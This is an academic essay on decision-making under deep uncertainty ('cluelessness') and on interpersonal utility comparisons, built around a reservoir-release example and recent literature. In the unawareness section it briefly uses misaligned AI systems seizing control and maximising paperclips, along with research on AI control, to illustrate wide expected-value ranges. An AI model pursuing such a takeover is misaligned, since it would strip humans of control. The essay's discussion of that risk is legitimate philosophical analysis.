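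The two probabilities have to match almost perfectly. If a dictator would do a million units of harm, a difference of four in a million between the probabilities would cancel the manager's margin. Greaves justifies the match with a form of the principle of indifference, which gives possibilities equal credence when the evidence favours none of them. For example, if all you know is that someone is about to flip a coin, your credence in heads should be 0.5. Lenman rejects the principle, as do many philosophers of probability. Greaves says that without something like it, we could not criticise a person who was 90% confident, for no reason, that releasing would lead to the dictator and holding would not.

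The usual objection, the problem of multiple partitions, is that the principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the same possibilities. Suppose you know only that a book's cover has a single colour. Dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of 1/2, while dividing them into ten colours gives it 1/10. Limiting the principle to natural divisions might exclude both of these, but it wouldn't resolve conflicts between continuous quantities such as a storm's speed and arrival time, which are equally natural ways to describe it. Suppose a storm 100 kilometres away is heading for the reservoir at between 25 and 50 kilometres an hour, so that it will arrive in two to four hours. The chance that it arrives within three hours is 1/2 if every arrival time is equally likely, but 2/3 if every speed is.

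Greaves concludes that the unrestricted principle is false but that some restricted version must be true, though nobody can yet state it. She argues that medical statistics depends on such a version, because the standard procedure starts from a "flat" prior, which favours no hypothesis, and that a patient who rejected all such reasoning would have no grounds for following a doctor's advice. Her argument is too strong, since some statisticians analyse trials without prior probabilities and doctors often know how common a disease is. But the dictator stories are a much easier case than the storm, because swapping "release" and "hold" turns each story into its partner, and there is no obvious rival way to divide them up.

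One can also try to do without the principle by arguing that an effect about which we have no evidence gives us no reason to revise an estimate, and that the sceptic must supply such a reason. But leaving distant effects out of the comparison gives the same answer as assuming that they balance, so anyone who argues this way must still justify treating them as balanced.

Lenman also objected to the move to expected utility because he thought saving one life counts for almost nothing beside such enormous unknown stakes. This seems to confuse how strong a reason is with how likely it is to decide which history is better. Saving a life is worth the same however large the unknown stakes are. He also complained that the calculation treats total ignorance of huge effects like knowledge that there are none. It does so when the manager chooses between releasing and holding, but not when the manager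 asks what more information would be worth. If distant effects typically change the difference between the actions by 100 units in either direction, following a bell curve, a perfect forecast of them would be worth about 38 units, twice the value of a perfect flood forecast. It would be worth nothing if the manager knew that there were no distant effects.

In 2014 Joanna Burch-Brown used statistics to reply to Lenman, arguing that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences even when nobody can trace the effects of a single act. The square-root rule shows how. Suppose releasing water has a foreseeable advantage of 4 over holding it in each of 250,000 similar storms, and the unforeseeable effects typically come to 1,000 each time. The foreseeable advantages total 1,000,000, while the unforeseeable effects typically total only 1,000 × √250,000 = 500,000. The policy of releasing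 then has about a 98% chance of turning out better overall, although each release had little more than an even chance. This depends on the unforeseeable effects having no tendency to favour holding. If they favoured it by an average of even 5 per storm, more repetitions would make the policy more likely to do harm overall.

### Must a moral theory be able to guide us?

Lenman's third premise is doubtful even if the other two are true. Suppose you must pull a lever left or right, and the fate of the world depends on which you choose, but you can't tell which is safe. You would conclude that you were in a terrible position, not that the fate of the world doesn't matter. Similarly, cluelessness limits what we know about how to help future people, but it isn't evidence that their lives don't count.

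The problem also affects non-consequentialists. As Greaves notes, any plausible moral theory gives some weight to consequences. Someone who believes in a duty not to lie will usually allow a lie that prevents a massacre, and then has to consider what else the lie might cause. Lenman thinks non-consequentialists can ordinarily treat unforeseeable consequences as morally irrelevant. This is hard to accept, because if you knew that opening a box would either cause a genocide or prevent one, but couldn't tell which, you should at least badly want to find out.

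Unforeseeable consequences are a bigger problem for strict consequentialists, who have nothing else to go on when they can't compare the consequences. People who recognise duties of honesty or loyalty still have those duties to guide them.

### When the reasons are not mirror images

Greaves thinks her own reply fails in what she calls complex cases. Three conditions define them:

- We have some reasons to think that the unforeseeable consequences of one action would systematically tend to be substantially better than those of another.
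- We have some reasons to think the opposite.
- It is unclear how to weigh these reasons against each other.

Her example is the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that distributes insecticide-treated bednets. Charity evaluators have ranked it near the top for the good it does per dollar. The standard calculation counts only deaths averted among children under five, each of which gives a child perhaps another 60 years of life. But saving a child also adds one person to the population for those years, and the child may later have children. On the other hand, parents may have fewer children when fewer of them die. If the population does end up larger, there are serious arguments both that this is bad and that it is good. The total effect on everyone else may well be bigger than the benefit to the child.

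Another pair of reasons concerns politics. Emily Clough, whom Greaves cites, worries that foreign-funded health services may weaken governments' motivation to provide their own, and citizens' motivation to demand them. That possible harm has to be weighed against the direct benefits to health.

The principle of indifference doesn't help here, because swapping "donate" and "don't donate" does not turn the case for overpopulation into the case for underpopulation. The two cases rest on different evidence about farming, climate, innovation and so on. Nobody has to assign a probability of exactly 0.5 just because the evidence on both sides is inconclusive. Greaves reports that many people who are otherwise drawn to giving hold back some or all of their money because they want more confidence that it would do good.

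### Choosing with a set of probabilities

A sceptic might answer that rational people must settle on a probability, and that the action with the higher expected utility is then the better one. Greaves allows that this may be correct, but she explores the alternative of imprecise credences, in which a set of probability functions represents a person's beliefs. The set contains every function that the evidence does not rule out in favour of another.

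Suppose a donor can buy either bednets or eye operations for the same price. The operations are worth 5 and have no effect on population. The nets are worth 10 to the children they save, and the resulting population growth is worth either +30 or −30 to everyone else. If *q* is the probability that the growth is good, the nets have an expected utility of 10 + 30*q* − 30(1 − *q*) = 60*q* − 20. The donor thinks any value of *q* from 0.3 to 0.7 is reasonable.

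| Probability that growth is good | Nets | Eye operations | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −2 | 5 | Operations |
| 0.5 | 10 | 5 | Nets |
| 0.7 | 22 | 5 | Nets |

The nets are better when *q* is above about 0.417, so which action is better depends on which of the donor's probabilities is used. Greaves considers three rules for such cases. Under the liberal rule, an action is permissible unless some single alternative beats it on every probability function in the set, so the donor may choose either. Under the restrictive rule, an action is permissible only if no alternative beats it on any function in the set, so whatever the donor does is wrong. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether either action is permissible, because each is better on only some of the functions.

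Two options can both be permissible under the liberal rule without being equally good. If the operations became slightly cheaper, so that the same money did 6 units of good instead of 5, that would break a tie in their favour. But the nets would still score anywhere from −2 to 22, so the donor could still choose either. Decision theorists call such options incomparable.

Greaves thinks the liberal rule is too permissive to explain why people find these choices so uncomfortable. It puts the donor in the position of Buridan's ass, which starved between two identical bales of hay, but most of us can pick a bale without distress. The restrictive rule makes every option wrong even when none involves anything terrible, and a donor who learns that everything is forbidden may as well pick arbitrarily. Greaves therefore tentatively prefers the rule that leaves permissibility indeterminate. She also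 notes that her three conditions fit decisions about going to war, having children or giving up caffeine. Most people make such choices without feeling paralysed, so either donors worry too much or the conditions don't explain their worry.

Andreas Mogensen argues in *Maximal Cluelessness* that the liberal rule, also known as the maximality rule, is plausible and that it conflicts with many of the cause rankings proposed by effective altruists, who try to do as much good as possible with their money and time. The rule can be alarmingly permissive. If the indirect effects of fighting malaria are uncertain enough, it permits giving to a hypothetical charity that spreads malaria as well as to one that fights it. Many people will take that as a reason to reject either the rule or the wide set of probabilities. A defender can answer that we can't directly perceive total consequences, and that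 our horror is at deliberately infecting children, which we have plenty of other reasons not to do.

### Outcomes that nobody has thought of

Greaves's donor can at least name the considerations on both sides. DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, is concerned with unawareness, which means not having conceived of some possible outcomes at all, or only in very coarse terms. DiGiovanni proposes a way to score actions in spite of it:

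1. List the hypotheses you can think of, and add a catch-all for every possibility they leave out.
2. Divide each hypothesis into more specific scenarios, and give each scenario a value.
3. Instead of one probability for each scenario, use every set of probabilities that seems reasonable.
4. Calculate the action's expected value with each set of probabilities.

The result is a range instead of a number. One action is better than another only if it scores higher under every set of probabilities. In one illustration, AI systems with the wrong goals take over and either use everything within reach to make paperclips or leave people 1% of it. One reasonable set of probabilities gives the first scenario 0.8 and the second 0.2, and another reverses the figures. If the scenarios were worth 0 and 100, the expected value of a takeover would be 20 under the first set and 80 under the second.

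DiGiovanni expects the ranges to be so wide that no action beats any other. One reason is the catch-all, which covers every possibility we haven't thought of. When someone thinks of a new way a project could backfire, they should presumably become more pessimistic about the catch-all, but it is very unclear by how much. The hypotheses that occur to us are also a biased sample. People who like to act may notice reasons for acting, and everyone hears more from friends than from strangers. Nobody knows which way these biases point on balance, and DiGiovanni distinguishes this from knowing that they cancel out.

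The other reason is that dividing hypotheses more finely helps little. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of features, and each combination is still vague about what matters. An action can go wrong because its intended result is worse than it appears, or because it fails to produce that result or has large side effects. DiGiovanni applies this to research on controlling AI systems. Such research might lower the probability of an AI takeover by two percentage points, or raise it by one, for instance by making companies complacent. DiGiovanni says such figures are "pulled out of thin air", and that this is the point, because nothing justifies more precise ones. Greaves and William MacAskill deny that reasonable uncertainty about work on AI risk is that wide.

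The argument has three premises, and *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* reproduces the first two in full. The normative premise is that preferring an action for its total consequences requires more than the action seeming good. We need a reason to expect that an idealised version of ourselves, able to add up all those consequences, would give it a higher expected value than the alternative. The conceptual premise is that a sufficiently coarse understanding of two actions' consequences gives us no such reason. The empirical premise is that our understanding is that coarse. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists should suspend judgment about which actions have better total consequences. Other reasons for acting, such as honesty and compassion, still apply. The reservoir verdict also still holds if the manager claims only that releasing water is better for the farmers and the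 town in this storm.

### Replies to the unawareness argument

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for discussing effective altruism, held a competition for critiques of the argument. It drew 76 essays (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges, who included DiGiovanni and Mogensen, found the winning essays promising but did not significantly change their minds. Several of the published entries defend acting on a best guess (EA Forum, *Cluelessness Critiques Week*, 2026).

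The best-guess reply starts from the fact that we always act without being aware of every possible consequence. Nobody can list all the ways a sandwich might cause a disaster, yet we eat lunch. DiGiovanni answers that we understand how food affects the body and have eaten many sandwiches, so no reasonable way of filling in the gaps would change the decision. Political forecasting is a better example for the best-guess reply. Forecasters can't list every possible development either, but they state precise probabilities, and the best of them have good records. The far future may just be a harder case of the same kind. But forecasters learn which of their hunches to trust by seeing how their questions resolve, and nobody has ever scored a forecast of an action's total consequences.

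People can also have good reasons they can't state. Mathematicians, for example, often sense that a conjecture is true long before anyone proves it. An unexplained judgment is therefore not necessarily arbitrary, but mathematicians eventually find out which of their hunches were right.

Suppose there are two hidden piles of heavy objects, and you have a few weak reasons to think the left one is heavier and a few different weak reasons to think the right one is. Then you learn that a breeze has blown a little dust from the right pile to the left. A defender of best guesses starts with a 50% chance that the left pile is heavier and should now bet on it. DiGiovanni would say that your reasons never balanced exactly, so a little dust can't settle which pile to bet on. Both views permit betting on the left pile, but only the first requires it. I find the first view more natural for the piles,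 where mistakes have no pattern. I find it less natural when the dust stands for the lives an action will foreseeably save and the piles for everything else it will do, since a systematic error about the piles could be enormous.

Another reply is that you can defer to someone better informed. If a researcher has studied evidence you can't examine and tells you that one action has better total consequences, her opinion is evidence for you, much as a doctor's is for a patient. This fits DiGiovanni's own normative premise, because a better-informed person's opinion is evidence of what your idealised self would think. But the researcher is human and may be as clueless as you are.

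A more careful version compares committing to an action now with gathering information first and then choosing. After gathering information, you can still pick the original action, and you will switch only if another option looks better given the new evidence. The argument doesn't require you to know in advance what you will learn. But it works only if gathering information closes off no options and has no large consequences of its own. A reservoir manager who waits for a forecast may run out of time to release the water, and a donor who waits will affect population and politics in ways as hard to assess as the effects of donating.

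Critics of the normative premise think it sets the standard too high. They point out that a weak chess player has a good reason to move a piece to defend the king, even without knowing what a grandmaster would do. But the reason is good because players have seen in many games that defended kings tend to survive. We have no such record for a rule of thumb about improving the whole future.

The empirical premise is easier to challenge. Suppose pressing a button would certainly kill everyone, and you are sure that this would be worse than the alternative. Then you are justified in preferring not to press it. We can move in small steps from this case to stopping an attempt that would probably kill everyone, then to stopping one that might, and eventually to lobbying a government about nuclear weapons. Each step adds ways for your action to backfire. For example, an attempt you don't stop may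 fail anyway and leave the survivors better prepared for the next one. It is hard to say where in this series a preference stops being justified, and DiGiovanni has to maintain that this happens before we reach any choice that people really face. The lack of a clear boundary doesn't refute that claim, but the claim still needs considerable support.

*Unawareness as a computational constraint* (West, 2026) treats unawareness as a shortage of thinking time. People may know the relevant facts without having worked out what they imply, and West argues that one can estimate how much this matters and keep deliberating accordingly. This is useful for implications we could work out, but it seems less useful for facts that nobody has discovered.

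In his winning essay, Elliott Thornley accepts ranges of expected value and argues that some comparisons are still justified. An evaluator might, for example, consider two probability functions reasonable.

| Action | Score on the first function | Score on the second |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 10 |
| C | 4 | 4 |
| Toss a fair coin between A and B | 5 | 5 |

If A, B and C are the only actions, the liberal rule permits C even though it is best on neither function, because neither A nor B beats it on both. The coin toss beats C on both, so the evaluator is justified in preferring the toss to C, and the conclusion that no such preference is ever justified is false. A remains permitted because it is best on the first function, so no action beats it on both. Jesse Clifton, the third judge, liked the argument but considered A's support very thin, because A may look terrible on other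 functions. Clifton also raised what seems a more serious doubt, about whether people can tell in practice which of their options resemble A and which resemble C.

Magnus Vinding's *Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification* criticises the liberal rule for being all-or-nothing. If the donor's probabilities that population growth is good run from 0.42 to 0.7, the nets score at least 5.2 and beat the eye operations. If the range starts at 0.41 instead, the nets' lowest score is 4.6 and the two options become incomparable. Such a tiny change shouldn't matter so much. Vinding suggests measuring how strongly the ranges favour one action, for example by dividing the difference between their midpoints by the sum of their half-widths. For the donor, this measure falls only from 1.02 to 0.95. Clifton replies that the edges of our ranges are too fuzzy to support even graded comparisons of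 total consequences. A reader commenting on the essay questions whether a set of probabilities contains any usable information beyond what all its members agree on.

A third prize-winning essay, published under a pseudonym, replaces the total with a judgment about which individuals an action helps or harms. The evaluator sets aside everyone for whom the answer is unclear and relies on the rest. A bednet is good for the child who sleeps under it, and if nobody else is identifiably worse off, that settles the choice. This captures what many donors probably care about. But Mogensen objects that because small acts change who will exist, it is not obvious who counts as the same person under two different actions. DiGiovanni raises the more practical worry that the donation may be good for some people in the far future and bad for others, and the evaluator would then have to weigh them against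 each other after all.

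## Can the utilities of different people be put on one scale?

The reservoir table lists a loss of 200 for the town in a flood and a loss of 40 for the farmers. Adding those numbers makes sense only if one unit on the town's scale stands for as much good or harm as one unit on the farmers'. Judging whether it does is an interpersonal comparison, and economists and philosophers have argued for most of a century about whether anyone can justify one.

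### Comparing levels and comparing gains

Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, illustrate the two main kinds of comparison. We compare levels of well-being when we judge that Queen Victoria was better off than an average Roman slave. We compare gains, which economists call comparing units, when we judge that the gap between their lives was larger than the gap between a child who gets an extra scoop of ice cream and one who doesn't. Knowing who is worse off doesn't tell us who would gain more. A patient with terminal cancer is worse off than one with a headache, but an aspirin may help the patient with the headache more.

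An evaluator who adds utilities has to compare gains but can ignore levels, as long as the same people exist whatever happens. Moving the zero of one group's scale shifts both actions' scores equally, so release still wins by 4. But if the manager divides the town's utilities by 5, the town's flood loss shrinks to 40, and holding scores 0.1 × −80 = −8 and wins. An evaluator who follows Rawls and gives priority to the worst-off person has to compare levels instead, which means knowing whether a farmer without water is worse off than a townsperson with a flooded house, but not by how much.

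*Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (List, 2002) gives a test for whether a comparison is meaningful. The comparison must stay true however we change the scales, provided the new numbers fit what we have measured equally well.

| What we can change without contradicting the measurements | Can we compare levels? | Can we compare gains? |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's zero and unit, separately | No | No |
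| Each person's zero separately, but only one unit for everyone | No | Yes |
| The spacing of the numbers, in the same way for everyone | Yes | No |
| The zero and unit, in the same way for everyone | Yes | Yes |

The zero and unit of each person's von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities are arbitrary, so we can't tell from people's choices between gambles whose gain is greater.

Without comparing utilities between people, it is hard to rank options for a group. The economist Kenneth Arrow looked for a rule that would turn everyone's utilities into one ranking for society. The rule had to work for any set of utilities, follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options only by people's utilities for that pair, and give nobody the power to dictate the result. Arrow proved that no such rule exists if utilities represent only the order of each person's preferences, and the impossibility remains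 with von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. List explains that suitable rules exist if we can compare either levels or gains of utility between people.

### The sceptical view

Arrow wrote in 1951 that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". The economist Lionel Robbins had argued in 1932 that introspection doesn't let one person measure what goes on in another's mind, and concluded that "there is no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people."

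William Stanley Jevons gave an older argument for why more evidence might not help. One person might feel everything a thousand times more strongly than another person with the same tastes. If every pleasure and pain were stronger in the same proportion, the two would make the same choices, and nobody would ever discover the difference.

Pivato (2010) reports in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* that Robbins regarded these comparisons as value judgements without scientific content, but accepted that such judgements had an important role in economics. It would be hard to do without them. In an example from *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being* (Greaves and Lederman, 2016), Donald gives $5 to buy a mosquito net for a child in a malarial region because he is sure that the child's expected gain is far greater than his own loss. A theory that implied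 he could not be right about this would be very hard to believe.

List accepts that observation alone can't settle these comparisons but denies that this makes them impossible. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's work on translation. Suppose speakers of an unfamiliar language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit appears. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", and Quine held that we couldn't tell which from anything in the speakers' behaviour. People translate anyway, because they share conventions for choosing among the translations that fit. List argues that we can likewise compare utilities if we assume a fixed link between utility and something observable, or judge that certain conditions count morally as equal.

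This is a good answer to the claim that comparisons are impossible. It is less useful for choosing between conventions, because different conventions don't stop translators from holding a conversation but may lead managers to disagree about whether to open the gates. Most of the proposals below are attempts to find a convention that people have reason to share.

### Shared feelings

If well-being consists of pleasure, as Bentham thought, the obvious way to compare people's well-being is through their bodies. People have similar brains, so similar brain activity presumably feels similar. But List argues that even far better evidence, including complete records of people's choices, facial expressions, heartbeats and neural activity, would not show whether two people with identical records feel alike or one feels everything a thousand times as strongly as the other.

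We can reasonably ignore the thousandfold hypothesis because it is needlessly complicated. But brains do differ, and smaller differences in feeling are more plausible. Cutting the town's utilities by 20% makes the two reservoir actions tie, and nobody can compare different people's feelings to within 20%.

Pivato suggests starting with comparisons people already make between their past and future selves. Someone may remember enjoying the piano less as a teenager, or expect to be happier after therapy. These selves can have quite different tastes and beliefs, so comparing them is a little like comparing two people. If everyone can judge minds close to their own, we might join many such judgements into a chain that connects very different people. However, the judgements must be consistent with each other, and people misremember how they felt.

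### Imagining being someone else

Many people want things other than pleasure, such as keeping a farm in the family. On the preference-satisfaction theory, a person's life goes better the more closely the world matches their preferences. The theory starts from a separate preference ranking for each person, and we can't tell from Ann's ranking how her gains compare with Bob's.

Harsanyi's solution was to use extended preferences, which are preferences about being different people in different situations. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena may also have an extended preference between eating meat as herself, with her own tastes, and eating fish as Laurence, with his. One person's extended preferences rank different people's lives, which lets us compare levels of utility. If these preferences also cover gambles over whose life one gets, and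 obey the usual axioms, they let us compare gains in utility.

Different people might have different extended preferences, and we would then have to choose whose to use. Harsanyi thought the differences would disappear if we described the lives fully enough. Tastes have causes, he argued, so we can include those causes in the descriptions and ask everyone to rank the resulting lives. Broome replied with the case of Olga, who values understanding above money, and Neil, who values money above understanding. Olga would rather be an academic with an academic's tastes and upbringing than a banker with a banker's. Neil has the opposite preference. Their upbringings caused these preferences too, and including the causes in the descriptions doesn't stop them from influencing how Olga and Neil rank the lives.

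Adler (2014), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, revised Harsanyi's proposal, which asked a spectator to imagine being the other person. Some attributes are so basic to who we are that we couldn't acquire them and remain ourselves, so Adler replaced this empathy with sympathy, meaning care and concern for the other person. He also allowed sympathetic spectators to disagree. Greaves and Lederman report that Adler counted one life as at least as good as another only if all the spectators ranked it at least as high.

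Requiring unanimity makes the comparisons trustworthy but very rare. In a large population, someone will probably think that education makes life worse, and that one dissenter would prevent us from saying that a life with more education is better than an otherwise identical life with less.

Greaves and Lederman go on to argue that every version of the proposal fails in one of three ways. Suppose Ann and Bob both prefer meat to fish, but everyone, including them, would rather be Ann eating fish than Bob eating meat, and would rather be Bob eating fish than Ann eating meat. If we respect each person's preferences about their own life and also whatever everyone agrees on, we get a circle:

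- Ann with meat is better off than Ann with fish.
- Ann with fish is better off than Bob with meat.
- Bob with meat is better off than Bob with fish.
- Bob with fish is better off than Ann with meat.

We can avoid such circles only if everyone's extended preferences agree with Bob's about Bob's life and with Ann's about Ann's. But ordinary rationality doesn't require this. Suppose Neil would rather be a banker than an academic. Olga may think so little of a banker's values that she would rather be a frustrated academic with Neil's tastes than a contented banker with the same tastes. A theory that counts her preference may therefore contradict Neil's own preferences about his life, and so abandon the preference-satisfaction theory it was meant to save.

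A defender can instead say that rational, informed people know what is better for whom and never prefer the worse life. Such people would agree about Neil's life, but Olga and Neil could still disagree about whether her life is better than his. The theory implies that lives are incomparable whenever two rational people disagree about them in this way, which leaves almost no comparisons between people.

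The last option is to say that all fully rational and informed people would have the same extended preferences. Then what Robert would prefer if he were rational depends on what Sarah would prefer, even when he doesn't care about her at all. The explanation also becomes circular, since a life is better because rational people prefer it, and people are rational partly because they prefer the better life.

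This is a strong case against deriving all comparisons from preferences. But someone who believes that well-being has another basis can still imagine another person's life to estimate how bad a flood would be.

### Giving everyone the same range

A normalisation is a rule that fixes the zero and unit of each person's utility scale so that we can add different people's utilities. The zero-one rule gives every person's worst outcome a utility of 0 and their best a utility of 1. In 1995 the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that anyone who takes well-being to be preference satisfaction has to use this rule. If two people are both at the bottom of their rankings, neither has any preferences satisfied, so neither can be worse off than the other. The same reasoning applies at the top.

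Hausman also thought the zero-one rule gave unacceptable results, and concluded that well-being is not preference satisfaction. Under the rule, someone with modest hopes who gets everything they want has a utility of 1, while someone who can imagine much greater happiness may have a low utility even in a comfortable life. Weintraub, in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, replied that Hausman's arguments for the rule fail, and that his standard for rejecting a theory of well-being would also count against other plausible theories.

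In the reservoir example, overtopping is the worst outcome for both groups (0) and a storm without loss is the best (1). A release puts the farmers halfway between, at 0.5, and leaves the town at 1, so it scores 0.5 + 1 = 1.5. Holding gives each group a 0.9 chance of 1 and a 0.1 chance of 0, so it scores 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and the verdict is to hold.

Sen objected that the rule is no fairer than others that look just as even-handed. For example, we could set everyone's worst outcome at 0 and make each person's utilities over the outcomes add up to 1. The farmers would then get 1/3 from a release and 2/3 from a storm without loss, while the town would get 1/2 from each. Release would score about 0.83 and holding 1.05.

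An outcome that won't happen can also change the zero-one rule's verdict. Suppose the manager adds a dam collapse to the list of outcomes, with a loss of 1,000 for each group, and then learns that its probability is zero whatever the manager does. The new worst outcome stretches both scales to a range of 1,000. Release now scores 0.98 + 1 = 1.98 and holding scores 1.976, so the verdict is to release. Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) note in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the zero-one rule "extremely unsatisfactory" because it lets such irrelevant options matter.

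Gonczarowski and Segev measure each person's range only over options where no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off. Adding the collapse would then change nothing. If the two reservoir actions are the options, holding raises the farmers' expected utility from −20 to −4 and lowers the town's from 0 to −20. The rule rescales each difference to 1, so the actions tie. With only two actions and opposed interests, the rule favors the action that more people prefer, however much more one side has to lose.

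### Giving everyone the same spread

In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord propose a different rule, which gives every person's utilities the same variance (the average squared distance from the mean). Variance depends on all the outcomes instead of just the best and worst. The rule is meant to give everyone an "equal say". They make that idea precise in two ways and show that, of the rules they consider, only equal variance follows from reasonable assumptions in both. They mainly discuss how to weigh conflicting moral theories, but they think the arguments are also relevant to comparing people.

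To apply the rule, the manager divides each group's utilities by their standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The farmers' utilities over the three outcomes are −20, 0 and −40, with a mean of −20 and a standard deviation of √(800/3), or about 16.3. The town's are 0, 0 and −200, with a standard deviation of about 94.3. Releasing has a score of −20/16.3, or about −1.22. Holding has a score of 0.1 × (−40/16.3 − 200/94.3), or about −0.46, so the manager should hold.

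| Scale | Release | Hold | Verdict | Value of a unit of the town's original loss, if a unit of the farmers' is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's original numbers | −20 | −24 | Release | 1 |
| Zero-one | 1.5 | 1.8 | Hold | 0.20 |
| Worst at 0, utilities sum to 1 | 0.83 | 1.05 | Hold | 0.15 |
| Equal variance | −1.22 | −0.46 | Hold | 0.17 |

All three normalisations result in a verdict for holding because they remove the same information. In the original numbers, a flood does five times as much harm to the town as to the farmers. A rule that gives both groups the same range or spread discards that ratio. If the manager had good grounds for the ratio, such as the number of homes in the path of the water, the three reversals are no reason to abandon it. Without such grounds, the 200 was a guess, and the original verdict was no more reliable than that guess.

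Equal say is a much less attractive principle for measuring harm than for voting, where we may not want to ask whose interests are greater. It gives a person who cares mildly about every outcome the same spread of utilities as a person for whom the outcomes are matters of life and death.

Normalising separately for each decision can also make the group's preferences cyclic. With two options, the zero-one and equal-variance rules both make everyone's preference equally strong, so the majority wins. Suppose one person ranks three plans A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. By two votes to one, the rules then choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove that every normalisation of this kind can produce such cycles when it is applied to one decision at a time. They recommend fixing the scales once, over all the decisions that might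 arise, and giving more weight to likelier ones. That avoids the cycles, but each farmer's influence on the storm decision then depends on guesses about other decisions the farmers may never face.

People can also exploit these rules by lying about their utilities. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* notes that no normalisation is immune to lying unless it makes someone a dictator or sometimes chooses an option that is worse for everyone. If the chance of overtopping were 0.3, the zero-one rule would score release at 1.5 and holding at 1.4. The farmers could pretend that a release was as bad for them as a flood, which would cut the score for release to 1, and the rule would then choose holding.

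### Looking for a common unit

People of different heights can agree on lengths because they use the same ruler. Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, look for something that could serve as a ruler for utilities. They call utilities comparable if there is a change we can make to any situation, in any feasible amount *t*, that raises every person's utility by exactly *t*:

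uᵢ(φₜ(x)) = uᵢ(x) + t for every person i

Here *x* is a situation and φₜ(x) is the same situation with *t* units of the change added. The change might be an extra quantity of some good or something abstract, such as a shift in probabilities. Adding two units and then three must give the same result as adding five.

In the reservoir example, several changes could serve as the common unit. One is moving a percentage point of probability from overtopping to a storm without loss. On the manager's numbers, this gains the farmers 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 and the town 0.01 × 200 = 2. Using it as the common unit counts those two gains as equal, which multiplies the farmers' utilities by five relative to the town's. The result is the same as zero-one scaling, and the manager should hold.

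A different change could serve as the ruler. Suppose one percentage point of probability moves from overtopping, and eight move from the outcome in which the farmers lose their water, to a storm without loss. The farmers gain 0.4 + 0.08 × 20 = 2, and the town gains 2 as before. Because these gains are already equal, the original utilities need no rescaling, and the manager should release water. Both changes benefit everyone and meet the definition, but they lead to opposite verdicts.

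A third possible common unit is an equal percentage increase in everyone's distance from their worst outcome. Adding up utilities in this unit amounts to multiplying those distances. Release leaves the farmers 20 above their worst outcome and the town 200 above its own, for a product of 4,000. Holding gives 36 × 180 = 6,480, so it ranks higher. Economists call this product the Nash social welfare function. Caradonna and Raines prove that when people who follow expected utility have sufficiently varied preferences, the only possible common units are shifts, proportional changes like this one, and combinations of the two.

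The definition excludes some utilities. If Ann and Bob have identical preferences but Bob's utilities are the squares of Ann's, no change can raise both utilities by the same amount everywhere. A common unit is also impossible if no change would benefit everyone. For example, three farms that divide a fixed supply of water have no common unit for their shares, because more for one means less for another. The method therefore cannot be used in some of the disputes where people most want it.

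Caradonna and Raines show that once utilities have a common unit, a planner who meets conditions much like Arrow's, treats people alike and uses only comparisons of gains must add the utilities up. This answers the complaint that utilitarians have no well-defined quantities to add. But they don't claim to measure what anyone feels, and they say that choosing between units requires further economic or moral reasons. Their test can show that a set of numbers makes no sense as a common scale, but the manager can't use it to determine which of the possible scales in the reservoir example measures how much the flood matters.

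### Money, health and life satisfaction

Governments usually pick something they can measure and treat each unit of it as equally valuable to everyone, without waiting for a theory of how to compare different people's utilities.

Money is the most common scale. Analysts ask people how much they would pay to get a benefit or avoid a harm, or infer it from their behavior, such as how much more they spend on houses away from a flood plain. They then add up the amounts. A policy passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers, whether or not they do so. Greaves and Lederman point out that this test relies on interpersonal comparisons, because it treats an extra dollar as worth the same to everyone, however rich they are. Economists once hoped the test would avoid such comparisons.

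That assumption favours people with money. Suppose the farmers would pay $2 million to avoid a release and $4 million to avoid a flood, while a poor town could pay only $8 million to avoid the flood. Holding has an expected cost of 0.1 × 12 = $1.2 million, less than the $2 million cost of a release. If the townspeople were richer and would pay $20 million, holding would cost $2.4 million and the manager should release.

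Caradonna and Raines give an example with taxes. Two households each have an income of 1. A third has an income of 2 and spends 80% of it on the first of two goods. The government can raise the same revenue by taxing either good.

| Tax | Total loss, counting equal percentage losses as equal | Total loss in money at fixed reference prices |
|---|---|---|
| On the first good | 0.65 | 1.55 |
| On the second good | 0.88 | 1.31 |

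The tax on the first good does less harm on the percentage scale and more on the money scale, where the richer household's large bill counts for more. The money figures have no common unit in Caradonna and Raines's sense, even though they use the same reference prices for everyone. The percentage scale has one, but it too relies on a judgement, namely that a 10% loss is equally bad for rich and poor.

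Health agencies often use quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health counts as 1, and being dead counts as 0. To value a condition in between, researchers may ask how many years in full health would be as good as ten years with the condition. If the answer is eight, each year with the condition counts as 0.8, and a cure that lasts ten years is worth 2 QALYs. Another method uses gambles between full health and death.

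This is a zero-one rule for health. It assumes that a year in full health is worth the same to someone who loves life as to someone who barely enjoys it, which many people find fair even if it is inaccurate. The choice of whom to survey is a known source of distortion. People who have never had a disability often rate life with it as worse than disabled people do. Using answers from people without the disability makes curing it look more valuable and extending a disabled person's life look less valuable. QALYs also leave out harms that don't affect health, so the farmers' lost water might not count.

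Life-satisfaction surveys cover more of life. People typically rate their satisfaction with their lives from 0 to 10, and an analyst can count one point for one person for one year as the unit of benefit. If a flood lowers the satisfaction of 1,000 people by half a point for two years, the loss is 1,000 units. An analyst who adds the answers assumes that the step from 3 to 4 is as large as the step from 7 to 8, and that Ann's steps are as large as Bob's.

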